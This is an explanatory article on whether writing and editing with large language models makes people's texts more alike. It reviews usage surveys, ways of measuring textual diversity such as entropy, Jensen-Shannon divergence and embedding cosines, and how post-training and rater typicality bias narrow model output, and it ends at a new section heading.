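# Homogenization of Voice and Ideas through AI-Assisted Writing and Editing

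## What does it mean for writing to become more alike?

Homogenization of writing means that texts by different people become more alike. For example, the essays in a class might all make the same argument, or the emails in an office might all take on the same tone. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers in psychology, linguistics and computer science have been studying whether this happens when many people write and edit with a few similar AI systems. Detecting it requires comparing texts by many people, so writers cannot tell from their own work alone whether it is happening.

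### Language models and the people who write with them

The systems in question are large language models, which generate text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is and choosing one to add. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns the statistical regularities of language. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes two common post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Both the original training text and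 post-training favour common patterns over rare ones.

More than 1 billion people now use ChatGPT, and writing is one of its three leading uses, along with practical guidance and looking things up, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that writing was the most common use in work-related conversations.

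Surveys give a better idea of how many people write this way, and how often. In an August 2025 YouGov poll of 1,147 US adult citizens, 60% said they never used AI to help them write. YouGov's 2026 follow-up, *Who uses AI to write?*, found that this share had fallen to 51%, while the share who did so at least weekly had risen from 12% to 17%. Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* reports similar levels from a representative US survey in January 2026. In that survey, 44% had used AI to revise their own writing and 40% to write a paragraph or more, and 15% did each at least weekly. Regular use was about twice as common among people with a bachelor's degree. In Britain, the research firm Verian found that 29% of adults use AI for letters, emails or other short messages.

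About half of American adults have written with AI, and perhaps one in six do it routinely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. The study's detection program looks for wording typical of AI, so it probably misses pages whose writers took an idea from a chatbot but wrote all the text themselves.

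### Four ways to use a model

"Writing with AI" covers activities that have little in common. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older theory by Flower and Hayes, in which a writer moves back and forth between planning what to express, translating the plan into sentences and reviewing the result. A writer can use a model for any of the three, and that choice determines which parts of the text the model can influence.

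In AI ideation, the model supplies ideas and the person selects or develops them, as when a novelist asks for ten possible endings and writes one of them. In co-writing, a person and a model both contribute text to the same piece. AI editing means that a model revises a draft that a person has already written. Post-editing reverses the roles: the model writes the draft and the person revises it. (Baumler and colleagues, for example, had people supply the details for wedding vows or a letter of apology, gave them a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini model and asked them to make it sound like themselves.)

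The answer options in YouGov's August 2025 survey roughly fit these categories. Among people who wrote with AI, 50% used it to generate ideas, 35% to write parts of a document, 48% to revise sentences or phrases and 33% to revise whole documents. Only 18% had it write whole documents that they then edited, and 8% sent such documents without editing them. Revision looks even more common in records of actual use. According to a United Nations University account of research on ChatGPT messages, two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text that the user supplied, although this figure includes translation and critique as well as editing.

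People mix these uses when they are free to choose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Some asked it for arguments, some wrote a first paragraph and had it finish the rest, some wanted comments on their own draft, and some requested the entire essay. Twelve of the 55 refused to generate any of their essay with it. We can learn little about any single use from an average over such a mixed group. This is a reason to prefer experiments that fix the use in advance, or at least to sort participants by use afterwards, as Abdulhai and colleagues did.

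A 2025 study by Reza and others, cited by Baumler and colleagues, found that the kind of help writers wanted from a model depended on the task. When personal style mattered, writers accepted help with planning but resisted help with wording and revision. When the content was the main contribution, they preferred to do the planning themselves and were more willing to let the model handle the wording.

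### Style, ideas and viewpoint

Newspaper opinion pieces about self-driving cars, for example, can resemble one another in style (sentence length, contractions, punctuation, favourite words), in ideas (whether the writer thinks of accident rates, lost jobs or access for disabled people) or in viewpoint (for, against or undecided). Sourati and colleagues divide the subject slightly differently, into language, perspective and reasoning. Reasoning, meaning the different ways people work through a problem, falls mostly under ideas here.

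Texts of the same kind already resemble each other in style. Letters of condolence, for example, share a solemn tone because of the occasion. Linguists attribute this likeness to register, which varies with the situation, or to genre, which varies with the format. Homogenization concerns the rest of style, which belongs to the individual writer. This is the writer's voice, meaning the habits of wording, syntax, tone and stance by which readers can recognise the writer.

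Writing can become more alike in one of these three ways without becoming more alike in the others, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other two. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The style changed a great deal, but the rewrites stayed close in meaning to their originals, averaging between 0.84 and 0.90 on a similarity score where 1 means identical. Random pairs of texts scored 0.22. Viewpoint did change in the essays about money and happiness, where extensive use of the model was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that took no side.

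### Better texts in a less varied set

Collective diversity is how much a set of texts by different people varies. It is a property of the set rather than of any single text, so it can fall even as the quality of each text rises. Suppose three people have each written a dull story and ask a model for a twist, and it gives them all the same one, that the narrator has been dead from the start. Each story may well be better for it, so someone who reads only one of them benefits, but someone who reads all three finds the same twist in each.

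*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which some participants could get ideas for a short story from GPT-4 and others wrote unaided. Evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. Those stories were also more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because every writer has a reason to use the help but the public ends up with a narrower range of stories.

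The pattern holds across experiments, at least for models of that period. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants, many of them on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It reports effects as g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single result from the average). People with AI did better on creative tasks than people without it (g = 0.27, a small effect by the usual rules of thumb), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86, a large effect). The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly, because a standard deviation of creativity scores is not the same unit as a standard deviation of a diversity measure.

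Some of the evidence that people cite for this pattern comes from text that AI wrote alone. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) includes a comparison by Moon, Green and Kushlev among its examples of AI-assisted work. In that comparison, human essays contributed roughly two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays GPT-4 wrote by itself. The result is good evidence that the model's essays resembled one another, but much weaker evidence about people who take some of its suggestions and ignore the rest.

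### Shift and narrowing

A set of texts can look more uniform because the average text has moved in some direction (a shift) or because the texts vary less around their average (narrowing). Only narrowing is homogenization in the strict sense.

To illustrate the difference with sentence length, suppose three writers average 12, 18 and 30 words a sentence, so the mean is 20. Variance, a common measure of spread, is the average of the squared distances from the mean. Here the distances are 8, 2 and 10, so the variance is (64 + 4 + 100) / 3, or 56. The table shows how four imaginary editors might change these writers' averages.

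| Editor | Words per sentence | Mean | Variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 18, 30 | 20 | 56 | |
| Pulls everyone towards a preferred length | 20, 22, 27 | 23 | about 8.7 | shift and narrowing |
| Adds five words to each | 17, 23, 35 | 25 | 56 | shift alone |
| Pulls everyone towards the existing mean | 17, 19, 24 | 20 | about 8.7 | narrowing alone |
| Adds five words, but only the third writer uses it | 12, 18, 35 | about 21.7 | about 95 | shift and *more* spread |

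The editor who adds five words to every writer's average sentence produces the largest shift in the table, but the three writers remain exactly as far apart as before. After the first editor's work, the first two writers differ by only two words a sentence. That is probably less than either of them varies from one page to the next, so sentence length no longer helps to tell them apart.

The last row matters for now because about half of American adults never write with AI. A tool that changes only its users' texts can make them differ more from everyone else's. This can increase the variety across all texts, even if the users' own texts are becoming more alike.

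A shift in how people write is much easier to notice than a loss of variety. Readers see at once when a phrase that chatbots favour turns up everywhere, but whether writing has become less varied has to be measured separately. Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 student essays from 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes in meaning were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were large and went mostly in the same direction. This is a clear shift, but if every essay had changed by the same amount in the same direction, the essays would still differ from one another as much as before. The study also found that the models' revisions made the essays less diverse, which is the result that bears on homogenization.

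Both changes occurred in van Nuenen's rewritten stories. The shift appeared under all three models, as first-person pronouns became rarer and words longer. The rewrites also lay closer together on the style measures, and matching them to their originals became very hard, with a success rate of 14.3% for GPT-5.4 and close to chance for the other two models. The vocabulary *within* each story became more varied, but collective diversity can fall even when this happens in every text, because it concerns variation between texts.

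### Print, style guides and spell-checkers

Technology made writing more uniform long before language models. Medieval English scribes spelled common words in many ways, often according to region. Printers who wanted to sell one text across the country had reason to use fewer spellings, and dictionaries later settled most of the remaining choices. Style guides standardised punctuation, capitals and citations within a newspaper or publishing house, and spell-checkers flagged words that weren't in the dictionary as people typed. These changes narrowed writing in the strict sense, and much of that narrowing was useful. Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardisation makes communication easier, and that a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects.

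A spell-checker compares words with a list and leaves the sentence, the argument and the opinion alone. Older tools applied rules, as van Nuenen notes, while current systems rephrase text and compress or elaborate its content. These systems also differ from human copy-editors, whose professional norm is to make small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice. Abdulhai and colleagues use that norm as their point of comparison. Human editors are also numerous and have different habits, whereas a few models now produce text for hundreds of millions of people.

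Sourati and colleagues also argue that language models influence people differently from schools, books and search engines. Those can make a culture more uniform too, but they pass on knowledge and methods that each person has to absorb and apply, and people change what they absorb. A language model delivers finished reasoning and wording, so this step, which would normally bring back individual differences, may never take place. The argument is plausible, but Sourati and colleagues do not measure how much print or schooling narrowed people's prose. In one respect schooling is the stronger influence, because it affects how a person writes for life, while a model's edit affects one text unless the writer picks up the model's habits and keeps them when writing alone.

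## How is similarity between texts measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers either score each text on a feature such as vocabulary richness and see how widely the scores vary, or they compare the texts directly with one another. The choice of measure matters because the same essays can become more alike on one measure and more varied on another.

### Scoring one text at a time

The simplest score is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8.

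Two other scores take account of how often each word occurs. Let p be a word's share of the text, which is 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each of the other three words. Shannon entropy, summed over the different words, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

It expresses in bits how hard it is to guess a word drawn at random from the text. The example has an entropy of 1.92 bits, and five different words would have 2.32. The Simpson index is

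D = Σ p²

The Simpson index (D) is the chance that two random draws from the text (putting the first word back) give the same word, here 0.28. More variety raises entropy and lowers the Simpson index, although some authors report 1 − D so that both go up. Rare words affect entropy more than they affect the Simpson index, which depends mostly on a few very common words.

Text length affects these scores, most of all the type-token ratio. Words like "the" and "of" recur, so the ratio falls as a text gets longer. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, pooled 100 essays that people had written with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. The pool ran to about 37,000 words, and its ratio was only 0.115.

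Models often change the length of the texts they edit, which is a practical problem for measures that depend on length, such as type-token ratio. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays. The average essay grew from 3,173 to 5,111 characters when the model was asked to strengthen the argument, but shrank to 2,865 when it was simply asked to improve the essay. Differences in type-token ratio between these versions would partly reflect their lengths.

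*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) uses three measures of lexical diversity that correct for text length. The moving-average type-token ratio is the ratio of different words to total words, averaged over every 50-word window in the text. MTLD is the average number of words it takes for the running ratio to drop below 0.72. The Maas score is (log N − log V) / (log N)², where N is the number of total words and V is the number of different words, and a lower score means more variety. Fitterer and colleagues found no loss of lexical diversity in news articles between 2018 and 2024. But all three measures describe variety *within* a text, so the result is weak evidence about whether the articles came to resemble one another. The researchers suspected that such measures could miss a loss of variety across a large collection.

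### How much the scores vary between writers

A statement about a set of texts needs the variance of the scores, (1/n) Σ (x − x̄)², where x̄ is the average of the n scores. Inoshita and colleagues turn this into a homogenization index:

HI = 1 − (variance after editing / variance before editing)

The index is 0 if the spread has not changed, 1 if all texts now score the same, and negative if the texts have become more varied. The imaginary editor who pulled three writers towards a preferred sentence length cut the variance from 56 to about 8.7, which gives an index of 0.85. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the index at 0, so it does not measure whether the average has moved.

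Levene's test checks whether two variances differ by more than chance would explain. It replaces each score with its distance from the group's average, |x − x̄|, and tests whether the typical distance is larger in one group than in the other. The Brown-Forsythe version uses the median instead of the average, so a few extreme texts have less influence.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used Levene's test to compare the variance of a complexity score before and after models rewrote people's drafts. The score averages five features of each text: the type-token ratio, entropy, the Simpson index, the number of words that occur only once, and the typical distance between grammatically linked words. Its variance mostly fell after rewriting, but this shows only that the texts became more alike in complexity. Two texts can be equally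 complex without sharing a word, and the average can stay the same while two of the features change in opposite directions.

### Comparing word choices directly

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often two writers use each word. If P and Q are the two writers' word distributions and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

The result is 0 bits when two writers use each word at the same rate as each other and 1 bit when they share no words.

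Suppose two writers choose between "but" and "however". One uses them at rates of (0.8, 0.2) and the other at (0.2, 0.8). Their average distribution, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 1 bit, and each writer's own distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The divergence is the difference, about 0.28 bits. A model then edits both writers' drafts, and their rates become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The average is unchanged, but each writer's entropy rises to 0.97 bits, so the divergence falls to about 0.03 bits.

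The gap between the writers' rates shrank by two-thirds, but the divergence shrank by about nine-tenths because, for small gaps, it grows roughly with the square of the gap. Each writer's own usage also became more varied, from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. Scoring the texts one at a time would correctly show this increase in variety but miss that the two writers had become much harder to tell apart.

Small samples make divergences unreliable. If each text contained only ten connectives, two texts by one writer who likes both words equally could easily split 6 to 4 and 4 to 6, which also gives 0.03 bits. Researchers can estimate how much difference chance produces by splitting one group of texts at random and comparing the halves, as Fitterer and colleagues did with articles from the same year.

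Word distributions also leave out phrases. Padmakumar and He counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, in essays written alone and with InstructGPT. The proportion of distinct single words was almost the same (0.119 alone and 0.115 with InstructGPT). The proportion of distinct five-word runs fell from 0.991 to 0.977, so the repeated share more than doubled, from 0.9% to 2.3%.

### Embeddings

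"The firm cut its prices" and "the company made everything cheaper" mean nearly the same thing and share almost no words. Embeddings can pick up such likenesses. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

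To measure similarity across a whole set of texts, some researchers average the cosine over all pairs. Others average the embeddings into a centroid and report how similar the texts are to it on average. If every embedding has length 1 and the average cosine between the n texts is s, the average similarity to the centroid is √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)s), or roughly √s in a large set. An average pairwise similarity of 0.49 and an average centroid similarity of 0.70 can therefore describe the same texts, and a reader who directly compares one study's pairwise figure with another's centroid figure will be misled. Both figures measure narrowing, while the distance between the centroids before and after editing measures shift.

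Topic strongly influences embeddings, so Padmakumar and He compared each essay only with others on the same topic. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) does the same with news articles on 9,267 topics.

Even within a topic, an ordinary embedding mixes style with content, so a rise in similarity could come from either. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) reports both embedding similarity and overlap in three-unit sequences for essays that a model wrote repeatedly from one prompt. The essays were very similar by embedding but shared much less exact wording. The Llama model's essays were about as varied as human ones by embedding. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) found that the names of people, places and organisations in a text also bias its measured similarity to other texts.

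Style embeddings are meant to isolate voice. Developers train them on pairs of texts by the same author, so that one person's texts get similar embeddings whatever the subject. This only works if the texts in each pair cover different subjects. People tend to return to the same topics, so an embedding can otherwise learn to recognise what someone writes about instead of how they write.

These scores vary in how well they match human judgment. *SEFORA* (2026) compares several of them with people's ratings of how similar pieces of feedback on student writing were. Word-overlap measures had correlations below 0.1 with the ratings, and several smaller embedding models stayed below 0.3. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only after the researchers put a sentence describing the task before each text. The news study found a correlation of 0.95 between cosine and perceived similarity,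 but tested only five pairs of articles. Embeddings seem good enough to compare large groups of texts, but a small difference between two individual texts probably shouldn't be taken seriously.

Many papers also show embeddings or other scores as dots on a two-dimensional plot. Inoshita and colleagues made theirs with UMAP, a method that tries to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours. UMAP does not preserve distances between clusters, so two overlapping groups can look well separated. It also evens out differences in density, so a tight cluster can look as wide as a loose one, which hides the narrowing the plot is meant to show. It is safer to calculate distances before reducing the data to two dimensions, as Inoshita and colleagues also did.

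### Why a score of 0.95 can mean very little

Sourati and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to compare original texts with language models' rewrites. They found that 87% of the cosine similarities were above 0.95 and concluded that the rewrites preserved the meaning. But that embedding model's scores fall only near the top of the 0-to-1 scale, so a score above 0.95 is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it seems.

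The best evidence for text-embedding-ada-002's baseline, the score it gives unrelated texts, comes from developers' tests. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user reports a score of 0.70 between a sentence about recession and a sentence about tulips. In *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002's embedding*, another reports 0.75 for two unrelated sentences that score 0.03 with a different embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A third developer, in the same thread, embedded 80,000 random texts and phrases and found no scores much below 0.7. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) also reports scores "always above 0.7", although it compares clauses with the story they came from. With OpenAI's later text-embedding-3-large, a user in *Cosine distance changing with new embedding models?* found much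 lower scores, 0.03 to 0.08, between flower arranging and American presidents.

The reason is that some embedding models place all texts in a narrow cone, so that every vector points partly in the same direction. As a simplification, suppose each embedding has a part that all texts share, which makes up a fraction b of its squared length, and a part specific to the text. Two unrelated texts then score b. If the specific parts of two texts have a similarity of r, the cosine is

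s = b + (1 − b)r

A large shared part therefore hides changes in the specific part. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports average cosines for random pairs ranging from 0.016 to 0.996 across 19 embedding models. The table applies the formula to four of these models, for an edit that leaves the specific parts with a similarity of 0.8.

| Embedding model | Average cosine of random pairs | Score for the same edit |
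|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.80 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.86 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

A researcher using all-mpnet-base might report that an edit changed the text substantially, while another using E5-large might report that the same edit preserved its meaning.

Rearranging the formula as r = (s − b) / (1 − b) also puts studies on a common scale. With a baseline of 0.70, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.83. The rewritten stories in van Nuenen's study scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against a baseline of 0.22, which becomes 0.79 to 0.87. Results that looked quite different are about the same on this scale. The conversion is rough because the baseline of 0.70 comes mostly from short phrases, and long texts of the same kind probably have a higher baseline.

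Sourati and colleagues had better evidence from human ratings. Four participants compared 20 rewrites with their originals, and the average rating was 2.97 on a three-point scale where 3 meant that only minor details differed. The rewrites probably kept the main information. This is compatible with the large shift that Abdulhai and colleagues found in model-revised essays, because a rewrite can score high and still make real changes. The scores for each pair also don't show whether all the texts moved in the same direction.

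Cosine similarities are much safer to compare within one embedding model than across models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six models on sentence pairs that people had rated. The pairs that one model scored near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1, while those that another model scored near 0.8 averaged 0.189. All six models still ranked the pairs in a similar order. Tacheny proposes fitting a curve for each model to convert its cosines into human ratings. A simpler remedy is to report the similarity of randomly chosen texts as a baseline. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), a study in which a model rewrote online comments to hide clues about their authors, reports a median similarity of 0.93 after one round of rewriting and 0.84 after three, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen comments.

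### Counting ideas and using a model as judge

Some researchers count ideas instead. Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They then grouped similar points and divided the number of groups by the number of points. The result depends heavily on how similar two points must be to count as one. For essays written without a model, 98% of the points were distinct under the strictest rule and 54% under the loosest. For InstructGPT essays, the figures were 95% and 49%. The InstructGPT essays scored lower under every rule tested, so the comparison is more trustworthy than any single count. However, the grouping relied on shared wording, so the same argument in different words could count twice.

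Language models can also rate texts directly, but their ratings differ. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) reports that ChatGPT rated a set of ChatGPT paraphrases as 89% similar in meaning to the originals, while Qwen 2.5 Max rated them 98% similar. Inoshita and colleagues review evidence that models give higher scores to longer answers, their own outputs and text that is more predictable to them. Any of these biases could affect a comparison between human and AI-assisted writing. Abdulhai and colleagues used a model to classify essays as for, against or neutral, so their finding that heavy AI use produced more neutral essays depends partly on whether the model classifies polished, qualified prose as neutral.

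Inoshita and colleagues' own study illustrates the problem. GPT-5 rated essays that GPT-5-mini had revised, on scales from 1 to 5. Before revision, the least cohesive third of the essays averaged 2.09 for cohesion and the most cohesive third 3.49. After GPT-5-mini revised them in response to a plain request for improvement, they averaged 4.07 and 4.12. The essays may really have become equally cohesive, or GPT-5 may give about a 4 to anything GPT-5-mini has revised. The researchers ran each rating three times and got stable results, but the results would also be stable if GPT-5 gave every revised essay a 4. Having people rate some of the essays without knowing which ones a model had revised would help to distinguish these explanations.

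### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test compares texts by many people writing on the same topics, with researchers randomly assigning who gets a model's help. Padmakumar and He came close to this by having each writer do one essay alone and one with each of two models, on three different topics in random order.

Researchers should also match the texts' lengths, either by setting a word limit or by comparing equal-sized samples from each text. They should not count pairs of texts as separate observations. Ten essays make 45 pairs, but each essay appears in nine of them, so a test that treats the pairs as independent will make the result look more certain than it is. A permutation test avoids this by randomly reassigning whole essays to the groups many times and checking how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one.

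Style and content need separate measures. For style, researchers can use sentence length, rates of common words like "but" and "however", or a style embedding. For content, they can have people check which arguments each essay makes. If style becomes more uniform by these measures while the arguments stay as varied as before, the model has affected the writers' voices but not their ideas.

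## Why do language models produce such similar text?

Different language models learn from much the same writing, so they learn the same common phrasings. Post-training then makes the most likely answers even more likely, so each model repeats them. For example, in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". All three stories they print are about a woman called Elara who has vanished and left her side of the bed cold.

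### What the shared style looks like

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 human texts of six kinds, from academic articles to television scripts. They gave models about 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with the human author's next 500 words. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "she left, closing the door") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. The models produced dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech.

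GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often. Such ratios can be misleading for rare words, but "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the essays about money and happiness had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives when people wrote them with a model. They link the drop in pronouns to a loss of arguments from personal experience.

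In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) asked professional writers what was wrong with model prose. Eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words, and the researchers merged the 50 resulting labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Their 8,035 edits make up the LAMP corpus.

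| Category | Typical problem | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "seemed to amplify" instead of "amplified" | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | run-on sentences, missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | telling readers what they can infer | 18% |
| Cliché | images that have lost their force | 17% |
| Purple prose | ornate description that conveys little | 17% with the two below |
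| Lack of specificity and detail | generalities in place of a scene | |
| Tense inconsistency | drifting between past and present | |

The shares were similar for all three models, although the prompt told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The models also used the same stock phrases, such as "hung in the air", and many of their sentences followed the same template ("a mix of pride and", "a sense of wonder and"). But the writers didn't edit any human paragraphs for comparison, so the shares don't show how much more common these faults are in model text than in human text. About 80% of the source paragraphs were literary fiction, and the categories probably suit fiction better than office email.

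The style seems fainter in scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model-modified text had more negations and adverbial clauses and fewer dates. But given one model-modified text and one human text, a classifier based on such features picked out the modified one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Learning from the same text

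*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many developers train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, especially those derived from the public archive Common Crawl. They also use similar architectures and the same training objective, next-token prediction. Their models should therefore learn roughly the same common phrasings.

This doesn't explain why any one model repeats itself so much. If half of all writers would compare time to a river, a model that had learned human habits perfectly would do so half the time, and its answers would be as varied as theirs. (Some variety would still disappear because of how people use chatbots. A person who sits down to write a story has memories that nobody else has, while thousands of users may send nearly the same one-line request.)

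Most of the repetition seems to come from post-training. Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 models before and after post-training. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, used most grammatical features at close to human rates. One simple type of classifier could tell their text from human text about 75% of the time, but it did far better with the post-trained models. Model size made little difference to style. Padmakumar and He found a similar contrast between essays people wrote with a base model and essays they wrote with a feedback-tuned one.

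Zhang and colleagues measured how much variety the Tulu 3 model lost at each stage of post-training, using versions that its developers had saved. Each version continued poems, and its diversity score was 1 minus the average cosine similarity between continuations, as a percentage. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

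About 70% of the fall therefore came before any training on preferences. Some of this loss is probably welcome, because base models follow instructions poorly and part of their variety is off-task text. The loss also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than the writing it should imitate, depending on the model and the data.

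### How training on preferences sharpens the choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback balances raters' preferences against a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the request, y is an answer and r is its reward. The model in training is π, and the earlier model is π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over π's answers, and is zero when the two models are identical. A larger β means a heavier penalty for moving away from π_ref.

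The whole expression equals β times the average of log[π_ref exp(r/β) / π]. Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the best possible π is that distribution itself:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Small differences in reward can therefore produce large differences in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 0.5, the higher-reward answer becomes about 7 times (e²) as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

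If two answers have the same reward, though, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. There are many equally good jokes about coffee, and this training should not make a model favour one of them more than it did before.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters do not in fact reward equally good answers equally. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read text as truer. If raters have this typicality bias, the reward contains an extra term for how probable the answer already was:

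r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum turns the extra term into a power of π_ref:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. If a model can choose between three equally good phrasings and α is twice as large as β, then γ = 3. The new probability of each phrasing is the cube of its old probability, divided by the sum of the cubes (0.16) so that the total is still 1.

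| Phrasing | Before | Cubed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The chance that two people who ask separately get the same phrasing rises from 38% to 64%. Sharpening can also make different models more alike. If a second model started with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 for the same phrasings, sharpening both models would raise the chance that a user of one gets the same phrasing as a user of the other from 37% to about 56%. This happens because the same phrasing is the most likely one in both models at the start. If their most likely phrasings differed, sharpening could make the models less alike, so the overlap in training data matters here too.

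To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Typicality bias probably contributes to the loss of variety, but nobody has shown how much. If the bias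 is real, collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove it.

### Why a higher temperature gives only limited relief

Software that runs a language model usually has a setting called temperature (T), which controls how randomly it picks each token. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three phrasings were single tokens, a temperature of 3 would undo the cubing and restore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

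But temperature applies to every token, including those where only one continuation makes sense. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999 and 1,000 wrong ones share the remaining 0.001 equally. At a temperature of 3, the right token's probability falls to about 0.09, so the text would become incoherent within a few words.

Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave creativity tests to commercial models in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but soon produced gibberish, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got a better balance of variety and quality when they also changed the prompt.

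Sometimes the sharpening is too extreme for a higher temperature to reverse. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests where every option should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of the answers were the same option. In some cases that option's score was at least 14 units above the alternative on a logarithmic scale, which makes it over a million times as likely. At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

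### Do different companies' models resemble one another?

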